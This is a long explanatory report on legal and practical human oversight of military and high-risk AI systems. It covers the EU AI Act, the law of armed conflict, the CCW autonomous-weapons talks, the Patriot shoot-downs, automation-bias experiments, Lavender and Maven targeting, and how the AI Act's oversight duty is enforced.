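Suppose an army has a surveillance drone whose software detects people on foot in infrared images and points them out to an operator. The Act does not apply while the army uses the drone to watch for enemy patrols. The army then lends it for the summer to the national border force, which uses it to find people crossing away from official checkpoints.

If an army lends out a drone for border control over the summer, and the drone uses AI to detect people, the drone is high-risk during the loan. Annex III covers AI systems used in border control to detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks of travel documents. The human oversight duties apply if the loan takes place after 2 December 2027, and they end when the drone goes back to the army.

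By changing the system's purpose to a high-risk one, the border force probably takes on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's, including designing the system for effective oversight. But it did not build the drone, and the army may keep the manufacturer's test results secret. Without those results, the force cannot tell its operators how often the software mistakes a deer for a person or misses someone under trees. It might be easier for the force to buy a civilian drone with proper documentation than to borrow the army's.

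The force might claim the extra time the Act gives to systems already in use, which for public authorities runs until August 2030. The drone was in service before the deadline, but for a purpose the Act did not cover. It probably first comes under the Act when it is loaned, though no court has decided this.

A government could also claim that the whole operation protects national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The court associated national security with threats that could seriously destabilise a country. Armed saboteurs sent by a neighbouring state might qualify, but ordinary irregular crossings would not. If the guards use the system to look for both, they are not using it exclusively for national security.

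Aviation law does not fill the gap left by the Act's exemption, because the EU's basic regulation on civil aviation excludes military, police and border-control flights unless the member state chooses to apply it.

### The law of armed conflict

An army that sends an armed drone into battle must follow the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. It must distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. These rules cover every weapon. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that any weapon that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used", and explicitly included autonomous weapons.

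None of these rules requires a person to approve each target. The closest equivalent to a stop button is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but it does not expressly require anyone to keep watching. If a munition has no radio link after launch, its operator cannot learn from it that the target is not military, and the legal question becomes whether the attacker took reasonable precautions in deciding to launch it.

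Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Like aircraft certification, this review comes before use, but the state reviews its own weapon, need not publish the result, and answers to no outside authority for it. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

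A review can also go out of date. At an online consultation in January 2026, some observers of the Geneva talks objected that developers continuously update AI systems, and they wanted the draft text to require new training and technical support after such changes (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). ESMA sees the same problem in trading models that retrain every night.

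Some treaties cover particular weapons that act without a person choosing the victim. The 1997 Ottawa Convention, for example, bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. But Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the convention because of threats from Russia.

### What the European Defence Fund will not pay for

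The EU's one condition on autonomous weapons applies to funding. The European Defence Fund has almost €8 billion for defence research and development between 2021 and 2027. Article 10 of its founding law, Regulation (EU) 2021/697, bars the fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans.

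The fund cannot finance a drone that finds and attacks infantry if an operator has no way to intervene. A member state may still develop one with its own money. The rule requires only the possibility of control, so a weapon with a fully automatic mode could arguably qualify if an operator can switch that mode off. Lawyers have the same dispute about Article 14, which requires that people "can" oversee a system.

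The phrase "strikes against humans" is also unclear. A weapon that attacks radar vehicles is aimed at equipment but will usually kill the crew, and the regulation does not say whether that counts. The regulation also lets the fund support early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes, which makes sense because an army has to study a weapon to defend against it. Acheson reports that the January version of the Geneva draft had a similar exception, which some observers called a loophole because it would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures.

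### The Pentagon's directive

US Directive 3000.09 is the best-known national policy. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. The 2023 version appears to remain in force, and a working paper by the international lawyer Sari (2026) still cites it.

The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that no single level suits every case and that the phrase does not mean manual control of the weapon. News reports sometimes describe the directive as requiring a human in the loop, but it does not use those words as its standard.

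The directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or get further input from them. Trading firms confine algorithms to preset limits in a similar way. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

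The directive is a policy, so it binds only the department. The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change.

### Three standards, word by word

The fund, the directive and the Geneva draft each use a different phrase for the human role. Diplomats have argued over these seemingly small differences for years because they lead to different weapons.

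| Phrase | The qualifier | What the person contributes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | "Meaningful" sets a minimum: a token role fails | Control, meaning power over what the weapon does | A condition for EU defence funding; elsewhere a demand |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate levels" lets the amount vary, with no stated minimum | Judgment, which a commander can exercise entirely before launch | Binding inside the Pentagon |
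| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Context-appropriate" ties the amount to the situation | Judgement and control together | None: wording from a draft |

The Geneva phrase was meant to require both judgment and control. "Judgment" is the weaker word in one respect, because a commander can exercise it by studying the intelligence carefully and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall, leaving no further control. A soldier who clicks "approve" every few seconds has formal control but may exercise very little judgment.

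Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a ten-kilometre square for air-defence vehicles for two hours, with no radio link after launch. This could be acceptable under the directive, because the commander chose the type of target, the area and the time. Under the Geneva phrase, whether it was acceptable would depend on the place. Those three limits may be enough control in an empty desert, but they may not be in a district where civilian lorries use the same roads and nobody is watching for two hours.

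Supporters of meaningful human control would ask what the commander understood about the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of such control. A commander who did not know that the software confuses launchers with cranes could not have set sensible limits. But "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, so a government and campaigners could easily disagree about whether a weapon meets the standard.

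### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft's 18 December version, specified that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did.

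The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report's central definition, in paragraph 25, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reproduces the definition.

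This definition depends on what a system can do, whereas the AI Act's rules depend mostly on the purpose stated by the system's provider. According to an automatic UN transcript, In den Bosch said for the record before the adoption that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a system's purpose or main function. A drone with an automatic mode would therefore fall within the definition even if its manual described that mode as a backup.

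In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that personnel have determined. A weapon sent against one tank column that a commander has identified seems to be outside the definition, but a weapon set to attack any tanks it finds in a valley is inside it, because the system selects which ones to attack.

Sari sees a problem with applying the phrase "operating together" to networks. It is looser than the "functionally integrated" of earlier drafts, which suggested components that a weapon needs in order to work. If one sensor spots a target, a second confirms it and a distant launcher fires, the combination may change with every attack. Equipment that is not a weapon could then need a weapons review because it might contribute to a weapon. EJIL: Talk! leaves open whether the states intended this.

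The wording on the human role also changed. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, was still defending the draft's paragraph 36 on human judgement and control. It also supported a paragraph requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (ICRC, 2026). Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats deleted wording on predictable and reliable operation in the last 15 hours of the talks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, the day before the adoption. Austria complained publicly that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

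In the final session, delegates called the surviving standard "control and human judgment". The phrase no longer includes "context-appropriate", and "human" now comes after "control", so it clearly describes only the judgment. A lawyer for a reluctant state could one day use that word order to argue that the control need not be human.

In a statement for the record, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood the word "must" in the report to restate duties that each state already has. The report recommended only that states endorse its contents without prejudice to later discussions. The report is useful as a shared vocabulary, but nobody could enforce it against an army.

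### The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that the law of armed conflict assumes that people make the decisions about particular attacks. It places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. If a weapon kills a family because its software misread a scene, the programmer may not have foreseen the error, the commander may have relied on an approved system, and a court may find that nobody intended or knew of the attack. A treaty could require someone to have enough control to be held responsible for the result.

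The ICRC's proposals show how it might do that. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. In a summary of its paper, the ICRC recommends also banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to military objectives "by nature". This category includes tanks wherever they are, but not schools, which become military objectives only if troops occupy them. A machine may not be able to detect that occupation from the shape of the building.

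The argument is strongest for weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to fight, gains protection at that moment. The weapon would have to recognise a raised hand or a wounded man crawling away, even in smoke, and enemy soldiers have good reason to try to fool it. A legal review before deployment can only estimate how often the weapon would make mistakes.

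Supporters also fear that every government will otherwise write its own standard. Austria warned the other parties in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The phrases in the Defence Fund's rules and the Pentagon's directive suggest that this has already happened. Delay also benefits those who wait, since states find it harder to give up weapons they have bought. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin that with further delay, technology risked advancing faster than the talks.

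### The case against one

Opponents reply that an unlawful attack is unlawful with or without a new treaty. Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. On this view, a treaty would either repeat existing duties or ban weapons that could have complied with them. Some of those weapons might spare civilians. For example, a guided munition that rechecks its target just before impact could abort if a bus appears, which an artillery shell cannot do. Even the General Assembly's resolution accepts that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances.

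Speed is another reason. Like staff at a trading firm, the crew of a warship facing thirty missiles can switch on an automated system but cannot approve each action it takes. A treaty that required them to approve every shot could make the ship easier to sink. The ICRC's proposals would largely avoid this, because incoming missiles are military objectives by nature and have nobody on board.

Compliance would also be hard to check. An inspector can count launchers but cannot easily see whether a drone waits for human approval, and a software update could quickly remove that step. A state that kept the rules might face an enemy that did not. This objection is serious, but it applies to much of the law of war. In 1995, states banned blinding laser weapons under the CCW, before armies had widely adopted them. They have largely kept to the ban, although it has no inspectors.

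Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, but that law does not settle how much a person must know or be able to do once the weapon is searching for targets, and states disagree about it. Russia itself calls human control an important element of compliance but says each state should decide what form it takes. A treaty could at least settle the question for the states that join it.

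### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the conference did not agree to this. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

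Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

The old mandate, as restated by the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW (2025), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Under the new one, states are "to elaborate by consensus" the instrument itself, in wording that Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) takes from the *Guardian*. In diplomatic language, to elaborate a text is to draft it. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, accordingly called the result a mandate to begin drafting, as quoted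 in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Campaigners called the result watered down.

Both descriptions are fair. Delegates can no longer spend sessions listing elements that an instrument might contain. But any one of 128 states can still block the text or its legal form, and the states that objected in November will be present in 2028.

A majority is not enough under this rule. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties, just over half, that were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. By the conference, its count of states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one had reached 98. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In den Bosch called this a risk before the conference. Such a treaty could be stricter and agreed sooner, and it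 might make autonomous weapons less acceptable even to countries that did not join. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, and neither has joined the mine ban.

### A supplier's terms as a control

While governments were negotiating, the AI company Anthropic sought contractual assurances from the Pentagon that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

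The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

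A supplier's terms have some advantages as a control. They can name a specific use, they don't need consensus among 128 states, and the supplier may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable. For example, a language model that summarises reports well may be unreliable at telling whether a person on a rooftop is holding a rifle or a broom.

The appeals ruling exposes the main weakness of limits set by suppliers. To enforce a limit, a supplier needs some control over the model after delivery, such as the power to change it or withdraw access. The court accepted that this control can itself be a danger, and an army has reason to worry about software that someone else could switch off during an operation. A supplier without such control has to rely on the buyer's promise, and may never learn whether the buyer has kept it.

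The government can also object that elected officials, not a company's managers, should decide how a country defends itself. That is a reasonable argument against letting suppliers set military policy, but not against letting a company decline a sale. The California judgment would not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that asks for none.

In civilian use, the AI Act will give some legal backing to the limits a provider sets on how its high-risk system is used, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If a European army bought the same system for targeting, Article 2(3) would exempt that use from the Act, and the provider could rely only on its contract to enforce those limits.

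## Human approval of targets in practice

People approve strikes under varied conditions that legal standards such as "meaningful human control" barely address. A missile-defence crew may have a minute to decide, while an intelligence officer may have days but thousands of names to review. A drone operator may lose the radio link before the drone reaches its target.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

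Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on such systems. Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot when it is in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.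 The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could have refused to fire, but they had little independent information to check the computer against, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

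Commanders then had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. Hawley describes how this failed when the system falsely reported a ballistic missile, an error that investigators later attributed to radar interference. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending to prepare the launchers but not to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

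An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the training. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the system faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights. A system that mistook one in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile would raise about four false alarms over that many flights. If it also detected all nine missiles, almost a third of its alarms would be false.

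The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the crews engaged all nine missiles and none caused any damage.

Giving operators more control would not help if they had lost the skill to use it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing that said operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules require. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience developers thought "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough.

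Human approval of every shot is not always practical. After the second accident, the Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot launches, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for them to approve each launch. Hawley accepts that a large attack would overwhelm people who tried to check each target. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

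Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The Tornado case partly supports this. The crew could not tighten the computer's criteria in the minute they had, but better communications and training could have helped them without any redesign.

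### An experiment on trusting target advice

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested how readily people change their minds about a target after receiving advice. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's.

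After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the participant could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

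Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

These rates measure reliance on the AI, which is not always a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart may do better by following a well-tested AI than by trusting their own judgment.

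The participants were also members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

| Response to the AI's advice | Public | Cadets |
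|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% of rounds | 3.9% of rounds |
| Rejected correct advice | 45.1% of rounds | 44.4% of rounds |

The cadets were better than the public at resisting bad advice but no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' resistance to bad advice. But the cadets also did much better in practice, with 77% correct against the public's 52%, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but this adjustment does not separate the effect of West Point's training from the effect of the kind of person it admits.

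Neither experiment shows how soldiers behave in war. Nobody died if a participant was wrong, and no commander demanded faster answers. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's label from the start. Forming an opinion first probably makes it easier to reject a bad suggestion, so real crews could do worse than the cadets.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

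People have more time to approve targets chosen from intelligence than they do in missile defence. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army in Gaza. The investigation relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* says Lavender ranked Gaza's entire population by how likely each person was to be a militant.

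According to the investigation quoted in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to examine the intelligence behind the machine's choices. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, checking only that the target was male.

The army denied this, saying that it does not use AI to designate people as targets (The Washington Times, 2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. An article copied in the AI Incident Database reports that the army's rules require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of targets. In November 2023, the army had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

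The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a database can also produce a ranking, and officers can skip a required check. Neither the rule nor one source's figure of 20 seconds is enough to establish how officers generally worked. The Guardian's report does not settle the question either, because it used the same sources as +972.

Kahn and colleagues think reports that officers decided within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders who set that level had more control over who became a target than the officers who approved the names.

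A source quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said that Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak. One person could approve them all in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Ynetnews, citing the sources, reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. A check that only confirmed the target was male would have missed every civilian man among them. The list does not show how many of these people the army attacked.

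In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that review can be thorough only if reviewers have at least as much time as all the items together need. Naito applies this to fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit work. An army, by contrast, can shorten its own list by requiring stronger evidence before it adds a name. If officers really had only 20 seconds per name, the shortage of time was partly their commanders' choice. The sources said that superiors constantly pressed them for more targets.

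### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This reduction in staff may mean that fewer people see each target and could notice a mistake.

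Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from March 2026 that US Central Command relied on Maven in the war against Iran. The system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Faster preparation does not mean that commanders approved strikes without thinking. They could have used the time saved to examine targets more closely, though the pace of the attacks makes that less likely.

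The link to civilian harm is less certain. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says reports have linked American military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran. Even if AI was used in a campaign, to show that it caused a particular death investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what other intelligence the commander had, and whether the commander would have ordered the strike anyway.

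### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. A small attack drone steered by its operator may miss if it loses the link just before impact. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The operator flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked object from one camera image to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. Operators can instead control the drone through a long optical fibre, which jammers cannot block. This keeps the operator in control until impact, but the fibre adds weight and can snag or break.

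With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target and when to hand over control. If an operator marks a lorry from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 100 km/h, the software has control for about 18 seconds. If the link is lost and a civilian car pulls up beside the lorry, nobody can call off the attack. The software might also start following the car if the two look similar. The operator can reduce the risk by handing over later, but then jamming is more likely to interrupt the attack before the handover.

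An operator has much less choice with a drone that searches an area for any vehicle of a certain type. The operator decides where to send it and what it may attack, but not which vehicle it hits. The definition that experts agreed in Geneva in September 2026 would probably cover this drone but not the one that follows a marked lorry.

Stop Killer Robots says armed forces are already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Such statements can be hard to interpret because people use "autonomous weapons" for both kinds of drone. Ukraine also has software, such as Delta and Kropyva, that combines battlefield data and recommends actions to people. It can help an operator find a target, but it does not steer the drone.

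### Does automation spare civilians?

Automation could protect civilians by correcting human mistakes. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. More trust in the system might have saved the passengers, unlike in the Tornado case, where less trust might have saved the aircraft's crew.

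The evidence from recent wars is weaker. The Israeli army says that Gospel, another of its targeting systems, helps it identify enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Critics call the system unproven. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that the tools could lead to violations of the laws of war.

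A system that makes each strike safer can still increase total harm if it leads to many more strikes. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month that kill two civilians each on average. If AI halves the deaths per strike but lets the army carry out 500 strikes a month, monthly civilian deaths rise from 200 to 500, even though the army could truthfully say that its strikes had become more precise. This matters in Gaza, where OPB reported that more than 22,000 targets were struck in about two months.

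The best evidence that human approval can hide a machine's decision comes from the Patriot reviews. Official investigators had access to the crews and the data, and they criticised their own side's training. Those cases show that approval can be nominal even when everyone follows the rules. The evidence on Lavender is testimony from insiders who took a risk by speaking, but outsiders cannot question them or check how typical their experience was.

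Secrecy limits the evidence available to both sides. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot, for example, is classified. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The army could support its denial with records of how long analysts spent on each name, how many they rejected and why. To support its claim about civilian casualties, it would also need to publish the results of comparable strikes planned with and without the software.

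## Checking and enforcing an oversight duty

An army can refuse to show outsiders how its officers approve targets, whereas a bank must let its supervisor see its loan files. From December 2027, national authorities will be able to inspect the AI systems listed in Annex III and penalise companies whose staff cannot oversee them effectively. They will have strong powers to obtain evidence, but so far they have little guidance on what it must show.

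### From complaint to fine

Suppose a bank starts using its own mortgage-scoring system in January 2028 and refuses a woman a loan in March. A clerk signed the refusal, but the woman suspects that the clerk never opened her file. Under the Act, as consolidated by Osborne Clarke, she can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance.

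Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The clerk could also report the bank, with protection under EU whistleblower law. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the woman to an investigation or a decision. She would be wise to complain to a data protection authority as well, because the GDPR requires it to look into her complaint and lets her go to court if it does nothing.

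For a bank, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise AI used by the police and border guards. Product safety authorities cover lifts and medical devices.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a provider sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the AI Office supervises the provider, while a national authority supervises the employer that uses the tool. Recruiters may miss errors because the tool's screen is badly designed or because they have too many files to review, and neither body is responsible for both problems. The national authority can ask the AI Office to examine the provider, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether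 it will.

The woman's case is simpler because the bank is both provider and deployer. The financial supervisor can inspect the bank's premises and demand full access to the system's documentation and to the data the bank used to train and test it. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. An equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain documents through the supervisor and, if they are not enough, ask the supervisor to organise a test of the system.

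The woman should not wait too long, because the bank only has to keep the system's logs for six months unless other law requires longer. Without the logs, it may be impossible to find out how long the clerk had her file open.

If the supervisor finds that each clerk signed 300 letters a day and saw only the score, it must order the bank to act within at most 15 working days, by correcting the breach, withdrawing the system or recalling it. A bank can hardly recruit and train enough reviewers in three weeks, so it may have to stop using the system for a while. If the bank does nothing, the supervisor can restrict or prohibit the system. The supervisor can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

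The bank may also have to pay a fine. The table shows the maximum amounts.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million | 7% |
| Duties of providers and deployers, including oversight | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for failing to provide oversight, but a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay no more than €120,000. When setting a fine, the authority has to consider how many people the breach affected, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated.

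Each member state decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies, so a benefits office might pay nothing for the same failure. The woman receives none of the bank's fine, and it does not reverse the refusal of her loan.

### Most providers examine themselves

Authorities will mostly get involved after a system is in use. Before that, providers in seven of the eight areas of Annex III assess their own systems' conformity with the Act. A bank that provides its own credit-scoring system, for example, examines its documentation and quality management, declares that the system meets the requirements and adds the CE mark, and no outsider has to check whether a clerk can spot a wrong score.

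The remaining area is biometrics, where a provider can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU recognises as a way to comply, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to test and certify. If the standard on human oversight is not ready in time, a company selling face recognition will need an outside assessment, while the bank will assess itself without a standard.

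There is a reasonable case for self-assessment, because providers know their systems best and EU law already relies on manufacturers' own declarations for many ordinary products. But human oversight is harder for a provider to test than a product like a toaster, because it also depends on the customer's staff, whom the provider may never meet. The provider also has a commercial interest in finding that its own screen works well.

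Authorities can correct false declarations later, though they may be tempted to look for the breaches that are easiest to find. The Act has a separate procedure for missing documents, missing CE marks and unregistered systems. An official can find these faults from a desk, but has to watch people use an override button to show that it is useless in practice.

### The unfinished standard

The Act sets no detection rate that overseers must meet. The standard on human oversight, which was meant to make the requirement more concrete, is late.

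In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop AI standards by April 2025. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, a new request moved the deadline to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to speed up the work.

The place of human oversight in these standards kept changing. In December 2025, AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, still listed it in a planned standard that also covered logging and transparency. In March 2026 it became part of a separate project on transparency and human oversight, according to a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2026). The current draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight alone. Germany's standards institute published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October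 (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It appears to have still been a draft in early December.

Work on other standards has gone faster. CEN and CENELEC adopted one on quality management in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Such a standard can help a provider organise its compliance work, but it is unlikely to settle how many errors an overseer is allowed to miss.

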